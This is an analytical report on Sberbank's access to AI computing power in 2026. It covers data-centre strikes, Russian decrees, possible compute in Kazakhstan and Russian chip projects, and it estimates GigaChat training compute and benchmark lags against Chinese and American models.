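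The strike on Sber on 14 October hit a data centre under construction in Balakovo, a city on the Volga. Photographs suggest that it damaged the building, according to The Insider's *Ukrainian drones attack Russia’s largest Sberbank data center* (2026). Vedyakhin confirmed the attack and said that all of the bank's systems were working normally, which is plausible because the site had not yet opened. The data centre was due for completion in the first quarter of 2027 and would have been Sber's largest, with about 120,000 servers.

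That number is weak evidence about GigaChat, because Sber agreed to build the centre in December 2020, well before it had a chatbot, and a bank of its size needs tens of thousands of ordinary servers for payments and records. A long delay could still hurt Sber's AI work by leaving it with GPUs and no suitable place to install them. GPU servers need far more electricity and cooling than ordinary ones, and Antipov says Russian data centres were short of free space even before the strikes.

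President Putin signed a decree in response on 2 November. It lets a government commission authorise companies to use data centres abroad, with the consent of the FSB, Russia's security service. Antipov says the measure is meant for temporary use, to keep Russian services running, and that the government still has to write the rules on which systems may move and when. Online retailers had been asking for such a measure because, since July 2025, Russian law has largely prohibited companies from using databases abroad when they collect citizens' personal data.

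The decree is of limited help with the chip shortage. It would help Sber keep GigaChat available if drones knocked out the machines that serve it. But the main obstacles to renting GPUs abroad for training were American sanctions and the reluctance of foreign owners to risk breaching them, and a Russian decree cannot remove either. The personal-data law, as Antipov describes it, was a lesser obstacle because a training run on public text involves no customer records.

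The decree could even reduce the computing capacity Sber has in Russia. It requires private data centres to reserve 10 percent of their space and capacity for the state and to hand it over within a day if the commission asks. The decree, as quoted by the Moskva news agency, exempts government bodies and certain types of state enterprise and institution. Sberbank is majority state-owned, but it is a joint-stock company, so it probably has to comply. It can keep using the reserved capacity until the commission asks for it. Putin also told the digital ministry to list spare capacity at private sites, according to The Moscow Times' *Putin Orders Private Data Centers to Set Aside 10% of Capacity* (2026).

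Kazakhstan is the most discussed location for Russian computing abroad. In October 2026 Freedom Holding, a large Kazakh financial group, announced plans for a $2 billion AI centre there. Its founder, Timur Turlov, said the group was already ordering a first cluster of up to 300 servers with Nvidia's B300, a chip two generations newer than Sber's A100s. If each server holds the usual eight GPUs, the cluster would have up to 2,400 GPUs and more than ten times the peak 16-bit speed of the two Christofari machines combined.

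A much larger project is under way at Ekibastuz, a coal-mining city in north-eastern Kazakhstan. *Why Kazakhstan Joined Both the American and Chinese AI Initiatives*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, reports that the Kazakh government plans to run 100,000 GPUs there with an American partner, Firebird, at a cost of $10 billion.

President Tokayev told Putin in November that Sberbank and Yandex were welcome in Kazakhstan. The newspaper Kommersant reported, citing unnamed sources, that Gref regularly discusses AI with Tokayev and often visits the Kazakh capital. Sber did not comment. None of these reports shows Sber using or booking computing power in Kazakhstan, from Freedom Holding or anyone else. Sber has not said publicly whether it will move any services abroad.

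The owners of these clusters have strong reasons to turn Sber away. Turlov was born in Russia but gave up his citizenship in 2022 and cut his business ties there, and Freedom's shares trade on Nasdaq. The US Treasury warned foreign banks in June 2024 that they could lose access to the dollar system for significant dealings with blocked Russian parties, including Sberbank. Kazakhstan also depends on Washington for chips. Both of its national supercomputers use Nvidia H200s, and RUSI notes that the first started late because the country had to wait for an American export licence. A Kazakh company caught renting GPUs to Sber could put the next licence at risk.

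American pressure is growing too. Kazakhstan has joined both an American-led AI initiative and a Chinese-led one, and RFE/RL's *In US-China AI Race, Kazakhstan Faces Pressure To Pick A Side* reported in September that Washington was signalling that Kazakhstan might not be able to stay in both. Sber could conceivably rent a small number of GPUs discreetly through another company. A training run on thousands of GPUs would be harder to hide, because the owner of a new cluster knows who is using most of it.

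### Russian-made chips

Sber has spent heavily on the Russian chip industry. In January 2026 it completed the purchase of 41.9 percent of Element, a listed microelectronics company, for 27 billion roubles (about $356 million), and after a tender offer that summer it held 49.8 percent, according to Kommersant. The first purchase cost more than the reported value of all the servers Shreya sent to Russia. The Sber subsidiary that bought the shares has since become the United Microelectronics Company, and the Russian government wants to use it to bring the country's chip factories together.

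Element accounts for about half of Russia's microelectronics output, but it mainly makes parts for defence and industry. Tom's Hardware reports that Russia's most advanced plans are for 65-nanometre production by 2030. The nanometre label roughly indicates how small a factory can make a chip's features, and leading manufacturers reached 65 nanometres around 2005. TSMC makes Nvidia's H100 with a 5-nanometre-class process, which fits dozens of times as many transistors into the same area. Owning half of Element may secure Sber a supply of simpler chips for bank cards or payment terminals, but Element will not produce a substitute for an Nvidia GPU this decade.

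Sber's other project is a processor that uses light to do part of the calculation, an approach that does not rely on making transistors smaller. Sber presented a prototype at its AI Journey conference on 28 November 2026. Language models spend most of their time multiplying large grids of numbers. The strength of a light signal can represent a number, and dimming the light by a set amount multiplies that number by another. This can use less energy than switching transistors, and the optical parts can be much larger than transistors.

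The prototype runs at 600 megahertz and performs just over one trillion operations a second. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion with 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones, which makes it between 1,000 and 2,000 times as fast, depending on the number format. Sber does not specify the format for its published figure, but optical processors usually work at low precision, so the 8-bit comparison is probably fairer. Sber would need about 250,000 of the prototypes to match the peak speed of Christofari Neo, and that match would be theoretical because nobody has shown that the prototypes can work together.

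The project may also have advanced less in 2026 than its published speeds suggest. In June, Sber said an earlier prototype performed more than one billion matrix multiplications a second. The trillion figure counts separate operations, and one matrix multiplication consists of many of them. If each multiplication involved about 1,000 operations, which would be a small matrix, the two figures describe the same speed. Andrei Belevtsev, who runs technological development at Sberbank, presented the processor as a way to make inference cheaper and more energy-efficient, and did not suggest that it would train GigaChat.

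## What the GigaChat models show about Sber's computing power

Sber does not say how much compute it uses to train GigaChat, but it publishes enough about the models for a rough estimate. The estimate starts with GigaChat 3 Ultra Preview, whose weights Sber released in November 2025, according to *Sber unveils open-source AI suite for Russian language & media* (Hipolito, 2025). The GigaChat compute totals and training times below come from simple arithmetic on public numbers, and Sber has not confirmed any of them.

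### The compute behind GigaChat 3 Ultra

GigaChat 3 Ultra is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of its parameters sit in groups called experts, and each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of them. According to Sber's release documentation, *GigaChat 3 Ultra & Lightning*, the model has about 702 billion parameters, of which about 36 billion are active for each token. Only the active parameters are used to process a token, but all 702 billion have to fit in the GPUs' memory.

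The standard formula for training compute is 6 × active parameters × training tokens. Processing a token takes two operations per active parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Calculating how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more.

The number of training tokens is the least certain figure. Sber mentions about 5.5 trillion tokens of AI-generated text but gives no total. The software directory SourceForge's *GigaChat 3 Ultra* lists 14 trillion, while the GPU rental company immers.cloud gives more than 20 trillion. Antipov (2026), in *Сбер выпустил ИИ-монстра с 708 млрд параметров. Забрать его может любой*, reports that Sber raised its target from about 11 trillion to 20 trillion tokens for GigaChat 4, so GigaChat 3 may have used fewer than 14 trillion.

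The formula gives about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for 14 trillion tokens, 2.4 × 10²⁴ for 11 trillion, and 4.3 × 10²⁴ for 20 trillion. The leading developers' totals are so much larger that this wide range hardly affects the comparison with them.

Christofari Neo, Sber's pre-war cluster of about 800 A100s, could have done this work in about a year, running at 40 percent of peak 16-bit speed with no other jobs. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at the same efficiency would have needed about three months.

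These times can be checked against DeepSeek-V3, which has a similar design. It has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million GPU-hours for the main training run on its H800s, which have the same peak 16-bit speed as H100s. The run therefore averaged 35 percent of the peak, so the 40 percent assumption is slightly high. At DeepSeek's rate, GigaChat 3 Ultra would have taken 1,000 H100s about 102 days instead of 88.

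The formula leaves out failed runs, smaller experiments and synthetic text generation. A model the size of GigaChat 3 Ultra would need about 4 × 10²³ FLOP to write 5.5 trillion tokens, which would add 13 percent to the total. The estimate also relies on Sber's statement that it trained the model from scratch, although the design was "inspired by DeepSeek V3". Starting from DeepSeek's published weights would have taken far less compute. For GigaChat 3.5 and 4, Sber has released checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), which make it easier for outsiders to test whether a model was trained from scratch.

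Even the highest of these estimates is small by the standards of the leading companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the compute used to train AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, was the first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is more than 30 times the estimate for GigaChat 3 Ultra, which came out nine months later. Extrapolating from past growth, Epoch AI expects about 30 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. The companies with the biggest training runs of 2026 rarely publish how much compute they used, but the largest run probably used well over 10²⁶ FLOP.

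### Signs of newer chips

Sber released two more large models in the 12 months after GigaChat 3 Ultra. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra came out in July 2026, according to IT Brief UK, and GigaChat 4 followed in November. Reuters has reported that the supercomputers on which Russia trains AI models predate the war, but if Sber used only such machines, GigaChat 3 Ultra would have been about the most it could train in a year.

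| | GigaChat 3 Ultra | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | GigaChat 4 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | November 2025 | July 2026 | November 2026 | December 2024 |
| Total parameters | 702 billion | 432 billion | 708 billion | 671 billion |
| Active parameters | 36 billion | 28 billion | 41 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 14 trillion (unconfirmed) | 11 trillion (probable) | 20 trillion (target) | 14.8 trillion |
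| Estimated compute, FLOP | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Time on 792 A100s | 12 months | 7 months | 19 months | 13 months |
| Time on 1,000 H100s | 3 months | 2 months | 5 months | 3 months |

Christofari Neo would have needed more than two years to train GigaChat 3.5 and GigaChat 4. With the older Christofari added at the same efficiency, training would still have taken about 16 months. Sber could have started on GigaChat 3.5 before it released GigaChat 3, so the timetable alone doesn't prove that Sber has newer machines.

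The number format used in training is better evidence. According to the model card for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra (the documentation published with the model), Sber trained it in native FP8 at every stage. The A100s in Christofari Neo would have to convert FP8 numbers to a larger format before multiplying them, which would cancel the speed gained by using FP8. The H100 can multiply FP8 numbers directly, as can the H800 and H20 versions made for China and the newer Blackwell chips. Huawei's Ascend 950 also handles FP8, but Gref was still hoping to obtain Chinese chips two months before GigaChat 3.5 came out. Sber therefore almost certainly trained the model on Nvidia chips newer than the A100.

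Sber had begun using FP8 for training by March. *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, Sber's model card for an improved version of GigaChat 3, describes the use of native FP8 in one late stage of training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

Other documents name the H100. *GigaChat-3.1-Ultra* (2026), the GigaChat team's entry of 26 March 2026 on the Russian benchmark MERA, lists 32 H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Sber's *GigaChat3.1 10B A1.8B* reports a speed test of a small model on one H100 of the SXM5 type, which goes into dedicated AI servers. The suggested setup for GigaChat 4 is two servers with eight H100s each, but that is advice to outside users and is little evidence of what Sber owns.

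The benchmark entries may not list the hardware that ran the model. Another MERA entry by the same team for the same model lists a single A100. One A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the model needs about 700 even in FP8, so the team probably listed the machine that sent the questions and ran the model elsewhere. The same could be true of the H100 entry, although 32 GPUs is a sensible number for running a model of this size.

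Sber's H100 tests and its claim to have trained in FP8 are hard to reconcile with Reuters' statement, unless the statement refers only to the large machines that Russian companies have announced. A company that obtains H100s through intermediaries has good reason to leave them out of a public ranking. Sber could also have spread its newer GPUs across several clusters too small to be called supercomputers.

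None of this shows how many H100s Sber uses, and the only documented number is 32. If the main training run for GigaChat 4 lasted four months, about the interval since GigaChat 3.5, it would have needed between 1,200 and 1,400 H100s. An eight-month run would have needed half as many. The longer run is quite possible, because companies do most of the training well before release. For example, Epoch AI matches the compute spending of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, with models released a quarter later.

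A cluster of 1,300 H100s would be about a sixth of the number in the Indian shipments to Russia, and would take about six years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. Sber may have several times that many and use most of them to answer users' questions or run experiments, but nothing it has published requires tens of thousands.

The documents also don't show who owns the GPUs or where they are. *Russia's Sber Open-Sources 702B Parameter Model Under MIT License*, on a site that covers AI tools, says Sber trained the 3.1 models on its own hardware, but this is second-hand. Sber could have rented some of the chips from another Russian company, or from a foreign one willing to risk American penalties.

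### Results from March to November 2026

GigaChat improved quickly in 2026, especially at programming. SWE-bench Verified, a common test, measures the percentage of real bugs in open-source software that a model can fix. Terminal-Bench 2 tests whether a model can complete tasks by typing commands into a computer. Sber reported both sets of scores below, but changed its methods or the version it tested between them.

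| | SWE-bench Verified, July 2026 card | SWE-bench Verified, GigaChat 4 report | Terminal-Bench 2, July 2026 card | Terminal-Bench 2, GigaChat 4 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GigaChat 3.1 Ultra (March) | 8.6 | – | 9 | – |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra (July) | 42.6 | 64.70 | 13.48 | 30.30 |
| GigaChat 4 (November) | – | 80.89 | – | 71.26 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 44.8 | – | 29.21 | – |

GigaChat's SWE-bench score rose by about 16 points in four months on a like-for-like comparison. In the technical report for GigaChat 4, which Antipov summarises, Sber gives the new model 80.89 and the older model 64.70. Using the older model's other score, 42.6, would overstate the gain. For the July tests, Sber used mini-swe-agent, a simple program that lets a model run commands, with a limit of 250 steps. It may have used a different program in November.

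Another possible reason is that the two scores belong to different versions of GigaChat 3.5. The July card covers the "instant" version, which answers without a long chain of reasoning. GigaChat 3.5 also had a separate reasoning version, while GigaChat 4 works in both modes (Faisal, 2026, *Russia's Sber Releases GigaChat 4*). Faisal reports that GigaChat 4 scored 80.82 in instant mode, almost the same as with reasoning.

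GigaChat 4 did much worse on DeepSWE, a test of longer software projects, scoring 35.40 to DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's 74.34. It also trailed DeepSeek's model on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, by 23.91 to 43.42. On Terminal-Bench 2 it scored 61.80, ahead of DeepSeek's model but behind Z.ai's GLM-5.3 (71.67) and Mistral Large 4 (77.78). Sber published these weak results itself, which makes its good results more credible.

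Sber's advertising is more selective. ITWeb's *GigaChat 4, Kandinsky 6.5 and other AI initiatives* (2026), a press release, places GigaChat 4 in the leading group on Sber's own combined score. It scored 86 points in Russian conversation, ahead of every rival tested, against 82 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5. But Alibaba had released Qwen 3.5 nine months earlier, and Faisal points out that Sber left out the newer Qwen 3.8 and another strong Chinese model, Kimi K3.

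### The lag behind Chinese and American models

A model's lag behind a rival can be measured by how much earlier the rival reached the same level. In March 2026, GigaChat 3.1 Ultra averaged 0.676 on Sber's tests, slightly above the 0.648 of DeepSeek's V3-0324, which had come out exactly a year earlier. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra came out in July and averaged 60.1, just below the 61.0 of DeepSeek V3.2, which was then seven months old. The second comparison slightly favors Sber because it used the version of V3.2 without extended reasoning.

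How far GigaChat 4 lags behind Chinese open-weight models depends on the test. The Chinese company MiniMax reported 80.2 on SWE-bench Verified for an open-weight model in February 2026, nine months before Sber reported 80.89. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek V3.2 had reached 25.1 in December 2025, so GigaChat was almost a year behind. The lag seems to be about seven to twelve months, and it is probably longer for the extended projects that DeepSWE tests.

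The best American models had reached these levels earlier still. Anthropic reported 80.9 on SWE-bench Verified for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, a year before GigaChat 4. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 24.8 on Humanity's Last Exam in August 2025, 15 months before GigaChat 4. Companies run these tests in different ways, so these lags are approximate. SWE-bench Verified is a poor measure of the current gap, because the strongest models have little room left to improve on it. The lag is therefore probably at least 12 to 15 months, about six months longer than Vedyakhin's estimate.

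There is little sign that the gap with the United States has closed since 2024. GigaChat MAX, which Sber presented in November 2024, scored 80 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. American models had reached that score more than a year earlier, according to Dubow's *Russian AI Struggles in Its Own Language* (2025).

In June 2025, GigaChat 2 MAX ranked sixth on the Russian-language benchmark MERA with a score of 0.67, according to *Import AI 417* (Clark, 2025). Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, a company at the AI frontier, took GigaChat as a sign that Russia would not compete there. GigaChat 3.1 Ultra later scored 0.712 but ranks only 22nd. More models have entered the ranking since, so the drop in rank overstates how far Sber fell behind, but its rivals were clearly improving too.

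### How much of the lag comes from chips

*GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper by Sber's developers, attributes the small number of models built specifically for Russian mainly to the computing resources required. Sber's training runs have also grown more slowly than the world's largest, which have typically grown four- or fivefold a year. By the estimates above, GigaChat 4 used about 60 percent more compute than GigaChat 3 Ultra had a year earlier. Sber has the money and the incentive to increase its training compute faster, so a shortage of GPUs is the most likely reason it hasn't.

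But Sber seems to use the compute it has fairly well. A base model is a model that hasn't yet been trained to hold a conversation or use tools, so its scores mostly reflect the main training run. GigaChat 3.1's base model scored slightly below DeepSeek V3.2's on general knowledge and slightly above it on mathematics and programming, after a similar amount of training. GigaChat 3.5's base model used about 40 percent less compute than GigaChat 3's but had a higher average in all three areas. Sber ran these tests itself and trained the models on synthetic questions and answers, which may have raised the scores. Even so, these results are the best evidence for Vedyakhin's argument that good engineering can make up for some of the missing chips.

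Sber also saves compute by using other developers' research. GigaChat 4 handles long documents with DeepSeek Sparse Attention, a published method that lets a model use only the most relevant parts of a text, and DeepSeek ran the experiments that showed the method worked.

GigaChat 3.1 fell furthest behind in the later stages of training. Its base model was close to DeepSeek's, but the finished model fixed 8.6 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSeek V3.2 fixed 44.8 percent. Sber had not yet used online reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. It added this method in GigaChat 3.5, a year and a half after DeepSeek published its own version. Generating the attempts takes a lot of GPUs, so a shortage of chips might well explain the delay, but so might a shortage of experienced researchers, many of whom Russia has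 lost since 2022.

The DeepSWE result also suggests that Sber is limited by something other than the size of model it can train. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the predecessor of the model that scored twice as high as GigaChat 4, has only 284 billion parameters. DeepSeek probably used more compute for reinforcement learning or had better practice problems, but it is hard to tell which from the scores.

Chinese companies also face American chip controls, and their best models trail the leading American ones by only some months. But the controls on China have been much looser than those on Russia, so this is weak evidence that chips matter less than Sber says. DeepSeek's parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, bought about 10,000 A100s before the controls began, more than 12 times as many as Christofari Neo contains. Nvidia then designed the H800 to comply with the rules for China and sold it there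 legally until October 2023. Chinese companies have also been able to rent Nvidia GPUs abroad and buy Huawei's chips at home, while Sber has to compete with them for those Huawei chips.

Compared with its Chinese rivals, Sber is short of chips more than money. Z.ai and MiniMax have disclosed spending in the low hundreds of millions of dollars a year on compute, while Sber makes a profit of roughly $20 billion a year. At $2 per GPU-hour, the rate DeepSeek used to calculate its own costs, the main training run for GigaChat 3 Ultra would have cost about $5 million. Sber's first purchase of shares in the chipmaker Element cost about 70 times as much. Catching up with the leaders would cost far more. Evgeny Chereshnev, a senior executive at the Russian conglomerate AFK Sistema, told TASS in June 2026 that creating and maintaining a world-class Russian model would take more than $10 billion. Ten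 billion dollars is about half of Sber's annual profit.

Staff numbers are harder to compare because Sber has not said how many of its IT specialists work on GigaChat or how many of its best researchers have left. DeepSeek's report on V3 lists about 200 contributors, so a strong model does not need an enormous team.

The French company Mistral can buy any Nvidia chip it can afford, but it also trails the leading American companies. Mistral Large 4 beat GigaChat 4 by about six points on Terminal-Bench 2, though the two models are in the same group on Sber's combined score. With unrestricted access to chips, Sber might have a somewhat better model and still be well behind OpenAI and Anthropic.
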